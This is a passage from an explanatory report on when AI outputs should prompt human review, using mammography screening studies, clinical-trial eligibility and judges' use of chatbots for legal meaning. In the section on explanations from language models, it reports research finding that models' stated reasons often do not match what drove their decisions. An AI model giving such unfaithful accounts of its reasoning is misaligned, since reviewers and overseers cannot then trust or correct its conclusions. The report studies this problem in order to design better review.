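A model's uncertainty can also trigger a human reading. In selective prediction, the model gives an answer only when it is confident enough and refers the remaining cases to people. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, describes a Dutch simulation by Sarah Verboom and colleagues with 41,469 past mammograms. The AI system decided alone when it was certain, and two radiologists read the other 61.9% of examinations. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 women, against 23.9 with ordinary double reading, and the detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000 with both methods. (The article prints these rates as percentages, which is impossible with only 332 screen-detected cancers in the whole dataset.)

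This saves a lot of reading, but Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the system was unsure about. An uncertainty rule may therefore send reviewers the cases where they are least likely to correct an error, so a value of r based on an average case would be too optimistic.

Conformal methods define "unsure" more precisely, using the AI scores of past patients whose outcomes are known. Suppose 95% of those with cancer scored above 0.2 and 95% of those without it scored below 0.6. A new score below 0.2 rules out cancer, a score above 0.6 rules out a healthy result, and a score in between goes to a person because both answers remain possible. With a small correction for the number of past patients, the method rules out the true answer for at most 5% of people in each group, on average. The service has to set the two limits separately. If it required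 only 95% accuracy overall, a system that called every woman healthy would pass, because more than 99% of them are healthy.

The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble past ones, so a new scanner or a younger screening population can invalidate it. It also applies to a group, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular woman's result is wrong.

Uncertainty in an AI output is a good reason for review when people would otherwise act on that output. When they would otherwise act on a radiologist's reading, an uncertain AI output gives them little reason to doubt that reading, and a high-confidence disagreement is more informative. Some services therefore review AI disagreements only when the AI's confidence is high. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, for example, the AI could send an examination to the consensus meeting only by giving it the highest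 score, 10.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, showed why this can work even if the AI system is less accurate overall than a radiologist. Their system had lower sensitivity and specificity than the average radiologist when used alone on mammograms from two new sites. They simulated using two thresholds so that the system decided only the most clearly normal and most clearly suspicious examinations. This raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 point compared with a radiologist alone. However, the simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI result, and the test set contained no cancers that the original screening had missed.

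### The PRAIM study

The German study described at the start, PRAIM, tested a similar arrangement in practice with 119 radiologists from July 2021 to February 2023. If either of the two radiologists found an examination suspicious, a consensus conference followed. The software analysed every examination but marked images only in its own viewer, and each radiologist chose whether to use that viewer for a given examination.

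Eisemann and colleagues assigned an examination to the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists had reported it in the AI viewer. This group contained 260,739 women, and both radiologists used the AI viewer for 107,769 of them. The other 201,079 women formed the control group.

Radiologists were free to choose a viewer after seeing which examinations the software had tagged as normal. Some read those in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this switching, which left the control group with a larger share of suspicious examinations. They corrected for it by weighting examinations according to who had read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal.

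After weighting, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. Before weighting, the detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had a higher recall rate, at 44.5 against 38.4. The finding that AI support did not increase recalls depends on the weighting. A check with a placebo in place of AI support found almost no difference between the groups, which suggests that the weighting worked, but random assignment would have been more convincing. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

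#### What the alerts found

The software rated 3,959 examinations in the AI group highly suspicious. Of these, 2,233 led to an alert, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48%). The table compares the alerts with the examinations that went to a consensus conference despite a normal tag. Those conferences took place because a radiologist was suspicious, and the AI result played no part.

| | AI suspicious, radiologist not | AI normal, radiologist suspicious |
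|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,233 alerts | 8,032 conferences |
| Women recalled | 541 (24%) | 1,905 (24%) |
| Cancers | 204 | 20 |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 38 | 1 |
| Cases per cancer found | 11 | 402 |

The two groups led to recalls equally often, but women recalled after an alert were far more likely to have cancer. With the first set of values (L = 100 and H = 10), the alerts gained 20,400 units and lost about 5,600. The conferences gained only 2,000 units and lost about 26,900, even if a conference of three radiologists counts for no more than one radiologist's second look. With L at 10,000 and H at 100, the conferences would roughly break even. Whether they are worthwhile therefore depends on how bad the service considers a missed cancer.

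Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds reading examinations that the software rated highly suspicious, 30 seconds reading those it left unclassified and 16 seconds reading those it tagged as normal. An alert therefore takes little of the radiologist's time, although each alert the radiologist accepts also requires a conference.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist could have sent some of these women to a conference anyway. But most of the cancers probably would have been missed, since 204 among 260,739 women is about 0.8 per 1,000, close to the overall difference of 1.0 per 1,000 between the groups. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have become invasive, and finding them prevents a smaller loss or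 none.

#### What happened after rejected alerts

Radiologists rejected the alerts for 1,156 women, and another 536 women were not recalled even though the radiologist had accepted the alert. Nobody yet knows how many of these 1,692 women had cancer. If none did, the chance that an alert marked a cancer the radiologist had initially missed was 9.1%, and reviewers corrected every error. If 5% had cancer, the chance was 13%, and reviewers corrected about 70% of the errors. The number of cancers found would be the same either way, so it can't show whether radiologists should have accepted more alerts.

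Eisemann and colleagues left this question to a follow-up of two to three years, which should also show whether the extra detections mean fewer cancers between screenings. In the MASAI trial, ecancer reports 82 such cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Different thresholds for the two directions

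When a radiologist has cleared an image, the error to correct is a missed cancer, and the risk of reviewing is a needless recall. When the radiologist has flagged it, the two harms are reversed, so in the first set of values L becomes 10 and H becomes 100. If the other values stay the same, the threshold rises from 3% to (1 + 5) / (5 + 5), or 60%. If reviewers wrongly cancelled 20% of the recalls that women needed, rather than 5%, the threshold would be 84%.

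These thresholds are high, but so is the chance that a recall is needless. In the screening example, 90% of the women the radiologist flagged were healthy, as were about 98% of the flagged women the AI system then cleared. Reviewing every recall, as German consensus conferences do, therefore makes sense whether or not the AI system disagrees.

The loss also depends on what happens if nobody holds a review. Woznitza and colleagues found 53 lung cancers in patients whose X-rays the radiologist had classified as normal and the AI system as abnormal. The median time to diagnosis for these cancers was 106 days, compared with 50 days for the 22 cancers where only the radiologist's report was abnormal, which was not much longer than the 38 days when both were abnormal. A radiologist's abnormal report usually leads to more tests, whereas a normal one may end the investigation, which is a reason to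 set a lower threshold for reopening normal reports.

When consultants and the AI system disagreed in the Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, whichever had flagged the image was usually right. But 70% of these disputed readings were of images that showed cancer, so the result can't guide the choice between them in ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer.

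A service also has to decide how low an AI score must be before it can safely skip a human reading. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated different cut-offs using 122,969 Norwegian examinations that an AI system had scored from 1 to 10. Treating scores of 1 to 5 as negative would have halved the human reading and lowered the detection rate from 0.61% to 0.60%. Treating all scores below 10 as negative would have lowered the rate to 0.53%.

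In September 2026, Vara announced European certification for software that can report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that PRAIM tested a different mode, in which radiologists still read every examination. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15% lower. The 20 cancers that radiologists found despite a normal tag would have gone undetected at that screening.

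To find errors in these unread examinations, Vara relies on a system that tracks each site's cancer detection and recall rates, among other signals, and returns the site to full human reading if they go outside set limits. A fall in detection could show that the software was missing cancers at a site, but without a second reading nobody would know which women to call back.

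## Conducting the review

Under the decision rule above, the threshold for holding a review is higher when reviewers are worse at correcting errors. How a service runs its reviews therefore affects which cases it should review.

### Correct flags that reviewers rejected

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied arbitration with the Google system described earlier. They used past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London screening centres, with records of any cancer that appeared within 39 months. In the human arm, the two original readers' decisions determined which cases needed arbitration. In the AI arm, the system's output replaced the second reader's decision. Pairs drawn from 22 accredited readers then carried out 8,732 arbitrations across both arms.

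At the centre that arbitrates only when readers disagree, arbitrations rose 142%, from 891 in the human arm to 2,158 in the AI arm. The other centre already arbitrates every recall, including those on which both readers agree, so its arbitrations rose only 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125. The AI arm still needed half as many initial readings. Warren and colleagues, who assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, report reductions in total reading time of 36% and 44% at the two centres. Under the same assumption, these counts imply a reduction of about a third at each. The saving would be smaller in practice because the system could not process 8.7% of examinations, which would still need two human readers.

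The table shows sensitivity for three groups of cancers, with specificity in the last row. Under "Before arbitration," a woman counts as recalled if either reader flagged her. Interval cancers are those that appear between screenings.

| | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
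| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer (44,879) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

After arbitration, the AI arm was at least as good as the human arm overall, but it had lost most of its main advantage, which was catching interval cancers. It caught 44 before arbitration, compared with 21 in the human arm, and 12 afterwards, compared with 8.

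The pairs overruled only 13 of the system's roughly 330 flags on cancers that the original readers had also found. But they overruled 80 of its roughly 105 flags (76%) on women whose cancers were found later, and 2,307 of its 3,124 flags (74%) on healthy women. So for the cancers that routine screening had missed, the pairs rejected correct flags about as often as false ones. If r, the chance that a review corrects a wrong conclusion, is 24% instead of 50%, and the other values in the first example stay the same, the threshold for a review rises from 3% to 6%.

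Some of these rejections were reasonable. Of the 93 correct AI recalls that pairs overruled, 84 had a known cancer location. In 36 of those, the system had marked the wrong place, so a pair that saw healthy tissue inside the box was correct about that area. In another 24 cases the system had marked only the cancer, and in 20 it had marked the cancer along with other places. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, of which the system had marked one. False marks may have distracted the readers, since overruled cases averaged 1.27 of them, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. Some cancers may also have been invisible, as most were when Swiss radiologists re-examined the screening images of women with interval cancers.

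### Who reviews

The Scottish service drew its two or three reviewers from a pool of five readers with at least five years' experience. Four of the 11 cancers they found had already been through ordinary arbitration. So earlier arbitration is not a reason to skip a review if the arbitrator did not see the AI output.

Extra reviewers use up much of the time that AI saves. De Vries and colleagues simulated a service in which the AI system replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader not to recall a woman. Reviewers checked the cases that only the system would recall. Human readings fell by 31% with one reviewer per case, 25% with two and 19% with three.

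In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the consensus panel consisted of the two original readers and a programme director. The original readers can explain what they saw, but they are judging their own conclusion and they outnumber the director. In PRAIM, the radiologist who had cleared an image was asked to respond to the alert. None of these studies compared different reviewers on the same cases, so choosing reviewers is a matter of judgement. At least one reviewer should be new to the case and have the authority to change the conclusion. The original reader can explain their reasoning after the new reviewer has recorded a verdict.

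Reviewers also need to know what the system tends to get wrong. Only one of the 22 readers in London had used AI before, and their training was a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases with the answers. In a survey after the study, 12 of the 21 who responded considered the system unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits, usually harmless). The German third-reader study supports similar caution about a different system, because none of the examinations that reached the top score on calcifications alone, with a score below 75 out of 100 for the marked region, turned out to show cancer.

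Knowing about one common error may not help reviewers catch others. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers rejected 63% of false AI marks on large calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. Practice cases should therefore include many of the false alarms that reviewers find hard to reject.

### Reading blind first

Reviewers, like the original readers, should record a reading before they see the AI output. In AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, researchers describe reading behaviour consistent with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. They advise vendors to focus on reducing wrong "normal" suggestions because readers may dismiss false alarms anyway. If so, a blind first reading matters most when the AI has cleared an image that a radiologist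 flagged.

The London pairs looked at the current and earlier mammograms before they saw the AI marks and the first reader's notes. This order was sensible, but they entered a decision only after seeing everything, so nobody can tell whose mind the marks changed. Recording a provisional decision before seeing the marks and notes would have shown this. At the Scottish centre, an ordinary reading takes 30 to 60 seconds on average, so two reviewers could each have read all 1,345 disputed cases blind in a combined 22 to 45 hours.

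The blind reading should not settle the case, however. When two radiologists have cleared an image, a third who reads it the same way will probably clear it too, because people tend to miss the same cancers. The AI mark helps by directing attention to a place the earlier readers passed over. After the blind reading, the reviewer should examine every marked place closely and then look over the rest of the image, since the mark may be in the wrong place.

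### Whether reviewers know which reading was the AI's

ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish trial, showed that a consensus panel may treat software's flags very differently from radiologists' flags. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports an analysis that Karin Dembrower and colleagues published in March 2025. Of 54,991 women, 5,480 went to the panel, which recalled 1,348. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

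| Who flagged the examination | Recalled by the panel | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The panel was three times as likely to recall women flagged by one radiologist as women flagged only by the AI system. Among recalled women, however, those flagged by the AI system were over six times as likely to have cancer. Invasive cancer was found in 13% of them, compared with 3.07% of those flagged by a radiologist, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the panel relied less on the software than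 on a fellow radiologist, which may have reduced the programme's benefit from AI. An accompanying editorial by Grimm (2025) is titled *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*.

#### Selection and strictness

Comparing 22% with 3.4% exaggerates the difference between the flags. A panel that recalls only the most suspicious 5% of a group will find a high cancer rate among them, while a more lenient panel will recall more healthy women and find a lower rate. Per flagged examination, the AI-only flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers as those from one radiologist, much less than the sixfold difference between the two percentages.

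The third-reader study shows how much the recall rate depends on the panel's strictness. Adding the AI system increased the number of consensus cases from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of recalls from 689 to 838. The panel recalled 149 of the 861 women whom only the system had flagged, or 17%, nearly four times the Swedish share. Yet it found only 10 cancers among them, or 12 per 1,000 AI-only flags, close to the Swedish figure of 10. The Scottish reviewers recalled 4% and found eight cancers per 1,000. These services used different software and thresholds, so the comparison is rough, but it provides little evidence that a more lenient panel would have found many more cancers in Sweden.

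The number of cancers among women whom the panel did not recall is still unknown. Dembrower and colleagues plan to count interval cancers once enough time has passed, and AuntMinnie quotes Grimm as saying that a fuller picture depends on that follow-up. Until then, the high cancer rate among the few AI flags that the panel accepted does not show that the panel should have accepted more.

Dembrower and colleagues also suggest that the AI system may respond to signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. The panel would then recall fewer of those women even if it trusted the software completely. The London results fit this explanation, since pairs readily accepted AI flags on cancers that people had already seen.

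#### Hiding or disclosing the source

Researchers can test the effect of mistrust by hiding whether a mark came from an AI system or a person. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists each read the mammograms of 220 women after either an AI system or one of five other radiologists had read them. Marks from the AI system and the radiologists all appeared as plain boxes. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the second reader learned whether the first reader was the AI system or a person.

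When second readers knew the first reader's identity, they corrected an error in 19.1% of readings (about 84 of 440), compared with 13.6% (about 60 of 440) when they did not. The abstract attributes the increase to learning that the first reader was AI, but the results section gives these figures for disclosing either identity. Knowing the first reader's identity may make second readers more careful, whether or not the first reader is AI.

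Second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks, all from the AI system. They knew the marks came from AI in seven of those cases but not in the other six. Mistrust of AI can hardly explain those six, unless the readers guessed the source from the marks. Most of the 13 cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, which again suggests the findings were hard to see.

This experiment weakly supports disclosure. The readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and 85 of the 220 women had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. The AI system also raised many false alarms at the threshold used, so extra scepticism helped. With a more accurate system or a rarer kind of error, the same scepticism could lead reviewers to reject correct findings more often.

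Reviewers also have a legitimate reason to know the source of a reading, because it helps them understand what information the reader had, such as whether earlier images were available. The best compromise is probably to hide the source until the reviewer has given a view on each marked place, and then reveal it. No study here tested that order.

Hiding whether a person or the AI flagged a case takes some organisation. Scottish reviewers saw only cases in which the AI system alone favoured recall, so unlabelled marks would not have hidden the source. A service could mix cases flagged by people and by software in the same batch and draw all the marks in the same style. The London study mixed cases from both arms in batches of ten, but the AI marks were on the images and the human marks were on paper. Hiding the source is easier with text. *Peerify* (2026) describes a task in which two language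 models label claims from peer reviews. When the labels differ, a person sees both in random order, without the models' names.

### What reasons reviewers see

Reviewers can learn very little from a box about why the system drew it. The Google system did not show scores to the London pairs, who were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the correct recalls they overruled, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. Warren and colleagues suggest, but did not test, displaying the type of finding, such as a mass or a calcification, and a confidence value for each box. This might help reviewers look for the right thing.

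The reasons people give also need checking. Scottish reviewers gave a reason for each of the 1,290 flags they dismissed. They dismissed 54% because the mammogram showed no notable change from earlier ones, 30% because the marked spot looked benign, and 7% because it was calcium in a blood vessel. They dismissed most of the rest because the spot was a surgical scar, earlier tests had found no cancer, or they saw nothing there.

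"No change" is a good reason because another person can check it against the earlier image, but it is not conclusive. Among the 93 correct AI recalls that London pairs overruled, 75% had earlier images, compared with about half of all cases in AI-arm arbitration. Readers said that those images had changed their decision in 66% of the overruled cases that had them, compared with 60% across the arm. A slow-growing cancer can look much the same from one screening to the next, although these figures do not prove that the comparison misled the readers. In the sample record above, the radiologist rejected an alert because the density had not changed since 2022. A reviewer should open both earlier examinations and check that they show the same spot, instead of relying on the radiologist's statement.

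Quick reviews can still be careful. The Scottish reviewers recalled 0.8% of women whose review took up to 30 seconds and 31% of those whose review took two to five minutes, probably because suspicious images take longer to assess. Even so, they found three of the 11 cancers in the quickest group.

#### Explanations from language models

A language model's explanation may be fluent without reflecting why the model reached its conclusion. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested whether models' explanations matched their decisions about which patients qualified for a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record to remove the model's stated reasons and ran the model again. For example, if the model had rejected someone only because of poor kidney function, it should accept the same patient once the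 record shows normal kidney function. Across six set-ups, the decision changed in 27% to 65% of the edited cases. Some edits were faulty (a clinician judged about 80% of a sample valid), so the exact rates are uncertain, but a reviewer cannot assume that refuting a model's stated reason is enough to settle the case.

The researchers built a system called VERDICT to address this problem. A language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical conditions. A solver, a program that checks whether all the conditions can be true at once, then makes the decision. VERDICT also lists its assumptions about missing information and the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision. When the researchers applied the same test and reran the whole process, the decision changed in 84% of cases.

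A list of decisive conditions helps a reviewer more than a paragraph of general justification because it identifies which facts to check. But the solver cannot detect translation mistakes. If the language model translates "aged 18 to 65" as "at least 18", the solver will correctly apply the wrong rule. The researchers warn that a formal derivation may make people check the underlying evidence less carefully, and recommend displaying that evidence at least as prominently as the solver's output.

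The reviewer should treat the AI judges' labels in the BLINDSPOT packet with the same caution. The labels belong in the packet, but the reviewer should open them only after reading the evidence and recording a first judgement.

### Which verdicts reviewers may give

The VERDICT project also reviewed the labels in its own test data. A panel of five GPT-5 judges, each with a differently worded prompt, had labelled patients as eligible or ineligible for particular trials. A clinician on the research team then judged 32 of these cases without seeing the panel's labels, and disagreed with the panel on 15.

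For each of the 15 cases, the clinician saw their own verdict, the panel's verdict, the reasoning of all five judges, and one to three further explanations that supported the panel. The clinician could revise the original verdict, leave it unchanged, or mark the case as ambiguous, meaning that both readings were clinically defensible. The clinician had to give a one-line reason, and the instructions made clear that keeping the original verdict was acceptable.

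The clinician marked 10 cases as ambiguous, revised four and left one unchanged. The reasons given show that the ambiguous cases mostly concerned missing information. A patient whose record doesn't mention a required condition is ineligible on a strict reading, but on the panel's reading, staff could check the condition at the screening visit. With only two verdicts available, the clinician would have had to call one of these defensible readings wrong. A policy on missing information would be a better remedy because it would settle all such cases at once.

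This audit is a good model for a form, but it is weak evidence about who was right. It involved one clinician, and all the reasoning shown favoured the panel except for the clinician's own verdict. The panel's reasons may have persuaded the clinician to give some of the 10 ambiguous verdicts, but there is no way to tell how many without a second reading that omits those reasons.

Ambiguous verdicts also affect later statistics. The clinician and the panel ended up agreeing on 21 of the 32 cases, or 66%. Counting each ambiguous case as half an agreement gives 81%, and counting it as full agreement gives 97%. The researchers report the two higher figures and argue that the 66% figure would contradict the clinician's written reasons. A service should report the number of ambiguous cases separately, so that readers can see how much they affect the agreement rate.

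Other work with text supports letting reviewers reach a verdict without declaring a winner. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders, who sort texts into categories. In studies where the humans were fairly consistent, average agreement between a model and one person (where 1 is perfect) was about 0.89 on texts that two other people had coded alike and 0.66 on texts they had coded differently. Many disagreements with a model therefore probably come from the text or the coding rules, and a reviewer who has to declare a winner will hide that.

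A review form should have separate options for ambiguous evidence and an uncertain reviewer, instead of a single "unsure" box, because the two need different responses. If the evidence supports two readings, the service needs a rule for choosing between them. If the reviewer cannot tell what the evidence shows, a better image or a more specialised reader may help. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) has language models check translations of English sentences into formal logic and answer yes, no or a question mark. The question mark keeps the model from rejecting a legitimate alternative, but it covers both an ambiguous sentence and an uncertain model.

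Reviewers should also be able to reject both readings. In *Peerify*, the human arbiter upheld one model in about 49% of disagreements and the other in about 41%, and supplied a different label in roughly 10%. In screening, both readings are wrong if the AI system marks healthy tissue and the human reader misses a cancer elsewhere in the image. If the review form has space only for whether the AI system was right, the reviewer would answer "no", and the woman could be sent home despite the cancer.

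A verdict on the evidence still has to lead to an action, even when the verdict is "ambiguous". A screening service should therefore decide in advance what to do when a woman's result is ambiguous. The Scottish instruction to recall women with subtle changes was close to such a rule.

### When reviewers split

In *AI-based image quality assessment of positioning in mammography*, three readers graded breast positioning on a four-level scale. All three agreed in 246 of 800 cases, and a majority vote settled another 515. Adjudicators settled 30 of the remaining 39. The other nine had no reliable interpretation because landmarks in the images were unclear. This rule is simple and allows a case to remain unresolved, but most of its results depend on votes that nobody had to justify. Unexplained votes are acceptable for grading image quality. When a vote would leave a possible cancer uninvestigated,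 the reviewers should first point to what they see and discuss it, in line with Kempt and Nagel's argument for a second physician.

If discussion doesn't settle the disagreement, the next step can depend on how bad each error would be. Suppose an AI flag leads to a review and the two reviewers split. The nearest equivalent in the Swedish data is the group of examinations that the AI system and one radiologist flagged, and the panel found cancer in about 10% of them. With the first set of values in the previous section, a further review was worthwhile when the chance of cancer was between 3% and 14%, so the service should call a third reviewer. If a missed cancer is as bad as 10,000 reviews and a needless recall is as bad as 100, immediate recall is better when the chance of cancer is above about 2%, so the service should recall the woman without a further review.

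The same reasoning suggests that some cases should skip the panel. Of the women flagged by the AI system and both radiologists, at least 28% had cancer, which is above the upper threshold for either set of values. The Swedish panel nevertheless declined to recall 17% of the women in this group. Warren and colleagues mention the related option of recalling women directly when the AI system's confidence is very high. That would prevent reviewers from rejecting a correct flag, but it needs good evidence that high confidence at that site means a high chance of cancer.

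### A recommended sequence

This sequence is for a disagreement about a screening image. For text, the marked places would be the disputed passages.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Assign two reviewers, at least one of them new to the case, with authority to change the conclusion. | Judgement. The studies used different panels but did not compare them. |
| 2. Mix cases flagged by people and by software, and draw all marks in the same style. | Judgement. An experiment with identical boxes shows that this is feasible. |
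| 3. Each reviewer reads the current and earlier images without marks and enters a provisional verdict. | Evidence that AI output can sway readers; judgement that this step improves arbitration. |
| 4. Reveal the marks but not their source. Each reviewer assesses every marked place, then looks over the whole image again. | Evidence that marks help reviewers find missed cancers and that some marks are in the wrong place; judgement on hiding the source. |
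| 5. Disclose the source, the original readers' reasons and the system's known errors. | Evidence from one small experiment that disclosure increases corrections; judgement on the timing. |
| 6. Each reviewer confirms the conclusion, changes it, rejects both readings, calls both defensible, or reports that the evidence is insufficient, with a reason that others can check. | Evidence from work with text that two verdicts are too few; judgement that the same holds for images. |
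| 7. Reviewers who differ discuss what they see. If they still differ, a third reviewer decides or the service takes a default action fixed in advance. | Judgement, using the service's own estimates of cost and error. |
| 8. Save the verdicts from steps 3, 4 and 6 separately, and mark the location of any finding on the image. | Judgement. Without these entries, nobody can later work out which step changed the result. |

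## Disagreements that no later fact will settle: legal texts and DNA mixtures

An insurer, unlike a screening service, has no later outcome to check its interpretation of a policy against. If it refuses a claim on the grounds that paint leaking from a bathtub is not "water", no later test will show whether it was right. A court may overrule the refusal, but its judgment would be another interpretation of the same words.

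DNA mixtures differ from legal texts in principle, because a suspect either left DNA on an object or did not. In most cases, though, nobody can find out independently of the DNA evidence. For both legal texts and DNA mixtures, nobody can count the errors in past cases, so the decision rule has no estimate of q, the chance that a conclusion is wrong. The triggering standard therefore has to rest on what people can check now: whether a reading stays the same when something irrelevant changes, how much qualified people differ about the same evidence, and whether each side can explain the difference.

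### Judge Newsom's case for asking a language model

American judges often give a disputed word its ordinary meaning, which is how an ordinary English speaker would understand it. They usually rely on dictionaries and their own intuition. In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom, of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, also consulted chatbots.

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the question was whether a contractor's installation of an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", which his insurance covered. ChatGPT's answer was that the installation "can be considered a part of landscaping". In *United States v. Deleon*, the question was whether a person threatened with a gun has been "physically restrained", which affects the defendant's sentence. Chatbots' definitions of the phrase emphasised physical force and physical barriers.

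*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes the core of Newsom's argument. Models learn from novels and dissertations as well as gossip magazines and comment threads, so Newsom expects them to make useful predictions about "how, in the main, ordinary people ordinarily use words". In *Deleon* he was more cautious and proposed using models alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools. He had also noticed that models sometimes gave subtly different answers to the same question. He says this "initially spooked" him but that he came to find it unremarkable, in a passage that Techdirt reproduces.

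Other judges have tried something similar. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes an animal cruelty case in which Judge Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals asked a model whether leaving a dog in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat would harm it. Deahl was testing a claim about common knowledge rather than the meaning of a word.

Some scholars treat the variation that worried Newsom as useful. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams ran each prompt 100 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo because they considered the distribution of answers better evidence of meaning than a single best answer. They asked whether "vehicle" includes a bus, a bicycle or a skateboard, and compared the answers with a survey of 2,835 English speakers. Kruse (2026) later simulated those participants with GPT-4o and found no statistically significant difference between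 the simulated and human distributions (p = 0.915). This is encouraging, but it concerns a single word, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the distributions are the same. The survey dates from 2020, so, as Kruse discusses, GPT-4o may have been trained on its results.

### How far the answers move

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, put Newsom's questions to Ministral-8B, a small open model. They asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping", and the model answered that it can be. When they added "If not, what would you call it?" to the question, it answered that the installation is not typically landscaping. Rewording the question about "physically restrained" produced a definition broad enough to include feeling emotionally held back.

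Waldon and colleagues call the danger "prompt shopping", after the older practice of searching dictionaries for a convenient definition. Their experiment shows that a neutral-looking change to a prompt can reverse an answer. It doesn't measure how often this happens, because they were looking for reversals and took only one answer to each prompt.

Purushothama and colleagues measured how often a model's conclusion changes with the wording of the question. They gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes, each with a policy definition and a loss that it might or might not cover. They asked about each dispute in nine ways, for example "is John covered by the insurance", "is John not covered", and "do you disagree with the following statement". The model reached the same conclusion with all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

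The best model tested, GPT-4, was more consistent than this result suggests. It gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 disputes, but to all nine in only five. Some of the wordings confuse even people, such as asking whether one disagrees with the statement that John is not covered. But the inconsistency isn't limited to those. When the researchers left out the four wordings that most often produced a different answer, only a third of the results were unanimous.

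Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* tested fewer disputes but many more wordings. Choi used Claude 3.5 to write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract scenarios, and found that several models' answers varied considerably with the wording. Purushothama and colleagues point out that some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so part of the variation may come from questions that no longer meant quite the same thing.

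In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win in 500 questions drawn from real cases. Even at a temperature of zero, which makes a model as predictable as possible, the models sometimes switched to the other party when asked the identical question again.

#### Newer models

Most of these models are now several generations old. Purushothama and colleagues summarise a follow-up in which Petersen and colleagues tested GPT-5 on similar disputes. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5's answers were relatively robust to changes in wording but still did not correlate well with people's.

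Tests outside law suggest that rewording a prompt still changes models' answers, particularly when the question is vague. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared 25 models that grade other texts. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's agreement with itself was 0.99 on whether a text was factual and 0.92 on whether it was coherent. When they reworded the prompt, agreement fell to 0.96 on factuality and 0.74 on coherence. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a similar pattern in five models. After rewording, average kappa was 0.69 for whether an answer stuck to its source material but only 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue. Whether a trampoline is landscaping is probably closer to a question about coherence or quality than to one about facts or sources, so lawyers should not assume that a newer model makes the wording irrelevant.

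Running the same prompt many times, as Engel and McAdams did, shows whether a model's answer varies between runs, but not whether it changes with the wording of the prompt. A model can give the same answer 100 times to one wording and the opposite answer 100 times to another.

#### Agreement with ordinary readers

Purushothama and colleagues also had answers from about 30 people for each dispute. GPT-4's answers came closest to these. With the best wording, and a cut-off that the researchers fitted to the human answers, it predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%.

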